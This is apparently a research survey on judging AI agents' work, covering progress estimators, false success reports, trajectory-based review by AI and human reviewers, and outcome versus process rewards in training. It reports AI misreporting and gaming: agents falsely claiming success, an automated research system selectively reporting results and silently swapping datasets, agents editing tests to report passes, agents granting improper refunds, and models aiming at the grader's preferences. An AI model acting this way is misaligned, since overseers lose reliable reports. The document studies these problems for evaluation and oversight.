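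Other video judges estimate progress throughout the attempt. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, use these estimates to measure efficiency. If $\Phi_t$ is the estimated progress at time $t$, from 0 to 1, the efficiency of an attempt that makes progress overall is essentially

$$\Phi_T \times \frac{\Phi_T - \Phi_0}{\sum_t |\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}|}$$

where $T$ is the end of the attempt. If progress goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the efficiency is 1. If the robot drops the object on the way and progress goes from 0 to 0.6, back to 0.2 and then to 1, the total change is 1.8 and the efficiency is $1/1.8$, or 0.56. Both attempts succeed.

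In a simulated task of handing over a microphone, a policy called DP completed 44% of its attempts and another called RDT completed all of them. But among completed attempts, DP was more efficient (94.9% against 84.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that DP works well when nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly from mistakes. Its successes may therefore have been the easier cases, so ranking robots only by the quality of their successes would be a mistake.

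These measures depend on the judge recognizing progress. Ji and colleagues tested this by showing judges two moments from the same recording and asking whether the later one was closer to the goal. Robo-Dopamine, a model trained on robot recordings, was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for Gemini 3 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.2. When the change was small, Robo-Dopamine was right 80% of the time, while Gemini (54%) and GPT-5.2 (47%) were close to guessing. The benchmark measured the size of these changes with a method from the work that introduced Robo-Dopamine, which may have favored that model. A progress estimate can also miss harm that doesn't delay the task, such as a scratched table.

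### Reaching the goal without reporting it

Embodied agents (AI models that act through a real or simulated body) can wrongly report success, like the software agents that announced refunds they had never made. They can also finish a task without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes in 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. The agent saw only what was in front of it, received no confirmation that its actions had worked, and had to end each episode with a report. The test software checked the home and the report separately.

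InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without reporting that it had. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the home. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often but usually reported it.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Made a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
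| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | At most 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

A benchmark that checked only the final scene would rate Doubao and InternVL as nearly equal. It would also miss the false reports, which are probably worse for the user than no report. Some tasks only asked whether a visible object was on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 answered correctly in 72.0% of these episodes, which is too low for someone who wants to know whether the stove is off.

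For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The researchers say that the models may have misjudged the situation, or may have used the report to end the episode. The test required a report and gave no feedback, so agents that can check their work might do better. Claude Sonnet 4 was also already an old model.

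The researchers then told agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points because it more often ended without reporting anything. Helping an agent act therefore doesn't necessarily help it recognize when it has finished.

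### Requiring evidence for a reported result

A benchmark can also require the agent to support its report with evidence. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments, such as finding the concentration of an acid. The agent operates a robot arm, reads the instruments through cameras, and submits a result with the readings it is based on. The software compares those readings with its own record. Even if the final answer is correct, the run fails unless every cited reading came from an instrument during that run and under the required conditions. A similar check would have exposed the agents in OverclaimBench that reported reading files they had never opened.

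The result must also be accurate, and the agent must put the equipment back. In the 30 experiments that ask for a particular quantity or setting, the best fixed guess would be accurate enough only 4% of the time on average. The accuracy requirement alone would therefore rule out most invented answers, so the check on readings mainly catches lucky guesses and badly run experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding on 41.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 35.7%. The main difficulty was physically carrying out the operations. On five of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90% when the software carried out every operation for the agents. But the three strongest agents also failed between 21% and 45% of the runs in which they had met every other requirement, because they hadn't met the last one, putting the equipment back.

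Checking the readings is easy here because the simulator records everything. A real laboratory would need instruments that store their readings where the agent can't change them.

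## Do reviewers catch more when they can see the steps?

AI reviewers usually catch more faults when they can see the steps. In the most direct comparison, an AI reviewer judging research projects was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The main studies of human reviewers don't settle the question, because every participant could see the steps. Clearer displays of those steps saved people time but barely changed how many errors they found.

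### Faults that a finished paper hides

Some AI systems now carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that can make a machine-learning method seem better than it is. A system might choose easy benchmarks over more suitable ones, train a method on examples later used to test it (data leakage), report only the metric that makes the results look best, or try many methods on the test data and report only the best one (post-hoc selection bias).

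Post-hoc selection is especially hard to spot in a paper. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will typically score about 59%. A paper that reports only that method will give a correctly calculated score and no sign of the other 19 attempts, which the log would list.

The AI Scientist v2 did select results this way. Luo and colleagues gave it five versions of a project, ranked by their scores on the data used to develop them. When the test scores followed the same order, the system never chose the lowest-ranked version. When they reversed the test scores, so that this version had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time.

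The papers also left out other problems. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It hadn't trained on the test data, but it had replaced the supplied datasets with smaller samples or invented ones, and the papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

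To test whether a reviewer could find such faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Both times, its instructions described the fault to look for.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
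|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

Detection of data leakage improved the most, probably because a leak is directly visible in the code that splits the data into training and test sets. But the two systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics, so Luo and colleagues created many of the cases by inserting these faults into existing projects. For data leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, so a reviewer with only the paper may have had nothing to find. This shows that a leak can be invisible in a paper, but not how often real leaks leave signs there.

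The published figures also combine logs with code. Code is arguably part of the finished product, and some journals already ask for it, so those journals may get some of this benefit without seeing any logs.

The remaining false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If the reviewer checked a sound project for all four faults, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm about 77% of the time. A reviewer like this could help a person decide where to look, but it couldn't be relied on to decide which papers to reject. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, perhaps even when given only the paper.

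### The last screenshot and the whole recording

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI judges of computer work, provides a second direct comparison. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a desktop computer. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair. A judge sees an instruction and a recording and must decide whether the recording satisfies the instruction. In one swapped case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon. The person then colors and exports the logo exactly as requested, so the finished job looks competent.

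The benchmark has 1,373 such cases, with a median of 121 steps. Scores are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. An open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 49.1% with the instruction and only the final screenshot. With the list of actions and no screenshots, it scored 57.7%. With all the screenshots and actions, it scored 77.6% on the harder cases and 96.0% on the easier ones. The first two tests used a different mix of cases, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

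But a final screenshot is a poor substitute for the end state. Most of the tasks use two applications, and the last screen may show only one of them. Someone who opened the exported logo would see the pentagon at once. So the result is good evidence against judging by the last screen, but weaker evidence that a judge needs the steps when it can inspect the finished files.

Lù and colleagues also compared two ways of giving a judge the whole recording. A direct judge received everything in one request, while a judge with tools worked like a coding agent, opening the log and whichever screenshots it chose.

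| Judge | Everything at once | With tools | Screenshots opened with tools, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

The scores are for the harder cases. The instructions asked judges to look at one or more screenshots, and Gemma 4 31B opened one on average, so its poor score with tools is unsurprising. But opening more screenshots isn't enough to raise a score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the most and gained almost nothing. The comparison also changed more than access to tools. Direct judges received shrunken screenshots, and for some models the researchers merged four screenshots into one image.

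Judges with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 with tools approved 10% of the faulty recordings and rejected 28% of the sound ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, shown everything at once, approved 38.5% of the faulty recordings and rejected 6% of the sound ones. Someone using a judge to approve payments would want GPT-5.5, while someone collecting examples of good work might accept Qwen's errors.

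Judges that can see the steps can still miss faults that only the steps reveal. They were worst at recognizing harmful side effects, where the work gets done but the recording also includes a costly or risky action that nobody requested. GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% of these, compared with 77.7% of the cases that missed the main goal, and no other judge with tools identified more than 12.1%. These figures understate how many bad recordings the judges rejected, because a judge also had to name the right type of mistake. But Claude Opus 4.7 approved one recording in which someone finished a project-management task and then posted to a company-wide channel without being asked.

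### Searching every screenshot for evidence

How a judge searches the record also matters. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that use websites and searches their records systematically. The verifier first turns the task into a list of separate criteria, without looking at what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. It scores the criteria with and without this visual evidence, so a false claim by the agent shows up as a difference between the two scores. A final pass looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

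The verifier gives each run a process score, which measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a yes-or-no outcome score for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. When GPT-5 attempted 597 web tasks from one benchmark, the verifier passed 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome. Users care mostly about the outcome, but a developer who looked only at the outcome score might try to fix an agent that had done nothing wrong.

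Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs labeled by their own experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. In the main comparison, the earlier judges ran on older models, but the researchers also tested them with GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses.

| Judge and model | False approvals, own labels | False approvals, outside labels | False rejections, own labels | False rejections, outside labels |
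|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

A newer model accounts for much of the drop in false approvals, though Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design. On their own labels, switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 removed 35 of the 44 points between its false-approval rate and the verifier's. Their better argument is that the newer model made the old judges stricter about everything, so they also rejected many more sound runs. The verifier had few false approvals, and on the researchers' labels it rejected less sound work than those upgraded judges did. On the outside labels, however, it rejected 31% of the sound runs, more than any other judge.

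The verifier's designers had refined it over 32 experiments by checking it against their own labels, so the 8% is also a better guide than the 1% to how it would do on new work. None of this compares judging with and without the steps, because WebVoyager and WebJudge also saw screenshots from throughout the run. The improvement came from a newer model and a more systematic search of similar evidence.

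The outside annotators also had the full record, and they still missed failures. They first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. After seeing its verdict and scores, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had identified failures that the annotators missed. Some annotators may simply have deferred to it, as radiologists in an earlier experiment did when they believed an AI system had assessed a mammogram.

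### When a longer record doesn't help

A trajectory also contains the agent's justifications for its work, which can mislead a judge just as a confident closing message can. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI verifiers chose patches better when they read the trajectory, though the agent's reasoning could mislead them. It also cites a study in which the full trajectory did not give the best balance between catching wrong patches and accepting right ones.

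Organizing the record seems to help. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models either the raw material from a software project or the same material sorted by fixed rules. The rules linked each request to the agent's actions and response, with references to the original evidence. One test used real coding sessions cut off just before the user objected to something, and the models had to identify the decision the user would question. Seven of the eight did better with the sorted version, although several of the gains were small.

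Seeing the steps may add less than one would expect when the goal is to rank agents. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), AI judges read complete coding sessions and scored the end result and aspects of the process separately. Across 15 agents, those that scored well on one measure usually scored well on all of them. The end-result score correlated at 0.89 with the score for following instructions and at 0.90 with the score for avoiding problems such as loops and missing checks.

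These correlations may be too high. The judges could see the whole session when they scored the end result, so a messy process could have lowered that score too. Automatic checks, such as running the project's tests, correlated less with the same two process scores (0.56 and 0.69).

### People trust steps that look reasonable

Microsoft researchers also ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

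In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes and believed the log when it showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two.

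Participants also found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tried three ways of condensing it: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short written summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged finished answers, with the full log still available.

| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time per answer |
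|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 525 seconds |

The display that focused most on the process was the worst at exposing errors. People often explained their mistakes by saying the steps looked sensible. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong number, and a flowchart of its steps would look the same as one for a correct run.

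The result is tentative because people used each display on different tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. People also took longer with the checklist and consulted the original log more often, so extra effort may explain some of its advantage. Several disliked being so far from the steps, and one said the checklist left the context "very torn apart".

The third study was better controlled. The researchers built the checklist into the full log, so that clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

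| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more right answers with the checklist than with the ordinary log. The checklist therefore didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in their false approvals.

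The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark. One participant complained that the check marks made the system seem "100% confident". A checklist based on independent evidence for each requirement might work much better, and the Universal Verifier is an attempt at something like this for AI judges.

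### Giving people the source instead of the story

Another approach is to make it easier for people to check the agent's sources. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first looked at how much of a typical log a reviewer needs. In 96 runs, web agents took an average of 12.3 steps, and only a quarter of the steps had any bearing on the final answer. The rest included failed attempts, scrolling and blocked pages.

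HANSEL picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer, reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. A user who notices this can correct the location on the page and get the right answer without starting again.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks each, and an ordinary chat interface with source links for another four. They had to submit the right answer to each task, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of them. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they rated the effort much lower with HANSEL (2.9 against 4.4 on a 7-point scale). They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

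HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages, and it found 86% of those that human annotators considered relevant. A reviewer who relied on it completely could miss a page that mattered. It also can't show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies raised the same concern about the displays they used. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search had been complete.

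### What such small studies can settle

With 48 verdicts per display, the third Magentic-UI study could detect only a very large change in accuracy. Its 4-point improvement has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so the linked checklist might have made people considerably better at judging answers or somewhat worse. A study would need about 250 verdicts per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85%, even if each verdict came from a different person. The time saved in identifying errors is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

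The evidence that HANSEL saves time is stronger, because the difference was large compared with the variation between trials. Participants in both studies also came from narrow groups: employees of one company, most of whom had used AI agents, and people around a university. They knew their job was to check the answers, and some redid the tasks in a browser. People at work would probably check less, so these studies may overstate how well human reviewers perform.

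Most importantly, every group in both projects, including the comparison groups, could read the steps. The studies therefore compare ways of presenting the steps, and don't show whether seeing them helps people at all. It probably helps sometimes, since some faults appear only in the steps. But sensible-looking steps can also reassure people about a wrong answer, and these studies don't show which effect is larger.

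### What a trajectory could tell a code reviewer

Estes and colleagues plan a similar comparison for code review. They will give reviewers of AI-written pull requests either the code changes alone, the raw trajectory, or a short summary of evidence taken from it, and will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. So far, they have only analyzed what a trajectory could contribute.

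They listed 11 things that reviewers want to know, mostly drawn from earlier research on code review. A trajectory directly shows only one of them, which is what AI model wrote the code and what it was asked to do. It gives partial information about most of the others. For example, it shows whether the agent reproduced the bug before trying to fix it, which related files it never opened, and which fixes it tried and abandoned. It can't show which colleague has the right expertise to review the change.

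The most useful contribution is probably information about testing. An agent may report that all tests passed when the only test was a script it had just written, or when it had changed a test between runs. The final code changes may not show this, because agents can delete their temporary scripts. Estes and colleagues propose a summary that states what each check ran and who wrote it, labels the agent's explanations as the agent's own claims, and links every item to a step in the trajectory. The last two measures might prevent some of the misplaced trust that the Magentic-UI displays produced, but the planned study has yet to test this.

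### Is reading the logs necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues go further and argue that no evaluation of agents is credible without analysis of the logs. They point out that people infer from a benchmark score that the agent has the ability in question, will be useful in real work, and will be safe to deploy. The score alone can't justify any of these conclusions because it doesn't show how the agent earned it.

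Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench, where dropping the flawed half of the tasks nearly doubled the average score. To find the flaws, they first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then gave AI judges the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand. In nine tasks, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

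Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail will raise any average, so some increase was inevitable. The removed tasks' average score, inferred from the figures, was only 1.6%. The increase would be misleading if those tasks were merely difficult, but the manual check found specific faults, and another team had independently found many of the same faults. Reading the logs only partly explains how the faults were found, because the failure rates narrowed the search and a careful reader might have found a contradiction between the policy and the official answer without opening a log.

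A second analysis depended more on the logs. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent for something the policy doesn't allow. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often agents gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The benchmark's final check can fail a run that ends with an improper refund, but an agent that refuses too much gets the same zero. The difference would matter to an airline because customers would soon learn which agent they could talk into a refund.

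Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect benchmark would make much of this work unnecessary, but they doubt that anyone can build one, because agents keep finding shortcuts that the designers didn't foresee. SWE-bench Verified supports their doubt, since engineers screened its tasks and still missed serious faults.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators use AI judges, which make mistakes of their own and would seem to need judges in turn. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. The cost does seem manageable. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 with tools cost about $0.40 per recording. Accuracy is the bigger worry, since the reviewer of AI-written research raised false alarms on 30% of the sound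 projects even with logs and code.

They recommend having people label a sample of logs not used to develop the judge's instructions, and reporting how often the judge agrees with those labels. They would also set the required accuracy according to the judge's purpose. Someone looking for an agent that deletes databases can tolerate false alarms, because such events are rare and a person can check each one, but must not miss any deletions. Someone estimating how often agents cheat has to limit both false alarms and misses. In either case, the labelers need enough time to check the agent's claims against the evidence, because a quick look at the steps can mislead them in the same way as the judge.

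## What happens when training rewards outputs or steps?

Training on outputs alone can teach a model to reach right answers through faulty reasoning, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Rewarding good steps can make the reasoning sounder, but penalizing a model for writing about its shortcuts can teach it to stop mentioning them.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores the individual steps. Training on human approval of finished answers is a form of outcome supervision.

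### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose a jacket costs $50, the shop takes 20% off, and delivery costs $5. The discount is $10, so the customer pays $45. A model that takes off only 10% and forgets the delivery charge will also answer $45, because its two mistakes cancel out. They don't cancel out for an $80 jacket:

| Method | $50 jacket | $80 jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 − 10 + 5 = 45 | 80 − 16 + 5 = 69 |
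| Takes off 10%, forgets delivery | 50 − 5 = 45 | 80 − 8 = 72 |

If the $50 jacket problem is in the training data, outcome supervision rewards the faulty solution as much as the correct one, because both reach the right answer. Process supervision would mark the discount step as wrong.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They trained a DeepMind language model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. For outcome supervision, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In testing, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and either gave the most common answer or used a reward model to help choose.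 Annotators then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each version.

| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who checked only the answers would have seen little difference between the two kinds of training. The rates of faulty reasoning are imprecise because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough. The process-trained model did better under either rule. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback, since one model imitated people and the other learned from its own attempts.

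Outcome supervision was much cheaper. It needed only the final number for each problem, while the written solutions ran to hundreds of tokens.

Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn to check steps without step labels. They trained one to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. The outcome-supervised model's rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when they trained it against this reward model instead of the answer key.

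They caution that this may not carry over to other work. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages bad steps. Elsewhere, bad behavior can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

### Step labels on competition problems

The best-known result in favor of process supervision comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. The researchers trained reward models to choose among solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer. Human labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each.

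The process-supervised reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step is therefore enough to give the solution a low score. If nine steps score 98% and one scores 20%, the solution scores about 17%.

This model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. On the calculus questions, the outcome-supervised model scored lower than taking the most common answer (68.9% against 80.0%).

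The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Their large process-supervised model replaced the human labelers. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. A single label for whether the whole solution was sound was second best, and checking only the final answer was worst. The gap between the last two probably comes from solutions like the faulty $45 one, which an answer check marks as correct. Step labels have a further advantage because they show where a solution went wrong.

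Lightman and colleagues argue that their findings fit the near-tie in final answers that Uesato and colleagues found. In their data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and process supervision did better only with more step labels. But they tested only how well a judge chooses among finished solutions, and deliberately left out the next stage, in which a model trains on the judge's scores and might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

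*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does include that stage, with small models on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 33.1% before training to 53.8% with outcome rewards and 63.7% with process rewards. A mixture of nine parts outcome reward to one part process reward reached 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone. There is no obvious reason a little process reward should hurt, so differences between training runs may explain some of these gaps.

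### Why reasoning models learn mostly from outcomes

Despite these results, developers came to rely mostly on outcomes to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer against a key or runs the code against tests. One reason is that a program can check millions of answers, while labeling steps takes a lot of human effort and may require expert knowledge.

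Developers can instead train a model to score the steps, but this scorer also makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such scores can exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better. Scorers may also work poorly on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing scorers typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

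An agent's steps are harder to judge than lines of algebra, because whether it should have opened a particular file may depend on what it found there. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore estimate the value of an agent's actions from the eventual outcome. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared type, which requires no step labels and no learned scorer that could be fooled. Such a check can confirm that the discount step produced a number, but not that the number was right.

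### How much can a final score teach?

There is also a theoretical argument that step labels are less necessary than they seem. Suppose a task has two steps with two options each, and the final score is the sum of the steps' hidden values:

| First step | Second step | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.9 |
| A | D | 0.4 |
| B | C | 0.6 |

Although nobody scored the individual steps, the total scores of the first two runs show that C is worth 0.5 more than D, and those of the first and third show that A is worth 0.3 more than B. B followed by D would therefore score 0.1, although no run tried that combination.

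Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this works much more generally. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average score of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average score according to the estimated step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

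Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ measures how well the recorded runs cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded runs did.

$C$ compares single steps rather than whole runs. Suppose the recorded runs choose between two actions equally often at each of ten steps, while the new policy always takes the first. At each step, the new policy takes that action twice as often as the recorded runs do, so $C = 2$. But it takes the complete ten-step path $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as often, so a guarantee based on whole runs would need far more data.

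The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- The recorded runs include the steps that a good policy would take.
- The final score is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The true reward function is among those under consideration.

The faulty jacket solution violates the second assumption because it gets full marks for two wrong steps. The theorem therefore applies to a grader whose scores are accurate but coarse, and doesn't cover one that approves faulty work.

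The guarantee is also weaker for language models than for robots. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so different runs share situations. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that begin differently never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case $C$ is essentially the ratio for whole runs, which is 1,024 in the example. The guarantee also weakens as tasks get longer. If $C$ stays the same, a task with ten times as many steps needs 1,000 times as many runs for the same bound, though real training may do better than the bound.

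The result covers learning from a fixed set of runs. Learning from outcomes alone can be much harder when a model has to explore for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward if the learner sees only the total reward, but roughly with the square of that complexity if it sees a reward for each step. The paper also gives an efficient method for a broad class of other problems, so the exponential growth is a worst case.

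Step scores can be calculated from outcomes. A developer has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts the successes. If 60% of attempts starting just before a step succeed, and 30% of those starting just after it do, the step scores −0.3. A second theorem by Jia and colleagues shows that if these scores are exact, the best policy is the same as with the original outcome reward. This method doesn't require human labelers, but it keeps any flaw in the outcome measure. For example, a step that exploits a weak test gets a good score because it raises the chance of passing.

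### Models that aim at the grader

A model trained on outcomes may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both kinds of model produce the same outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

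The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the quotation marks that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

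Each part of this design rules out another explanation. The documents described only preferences and never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The grader's preferences conflicted with somebody else's because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the users' preferred style.

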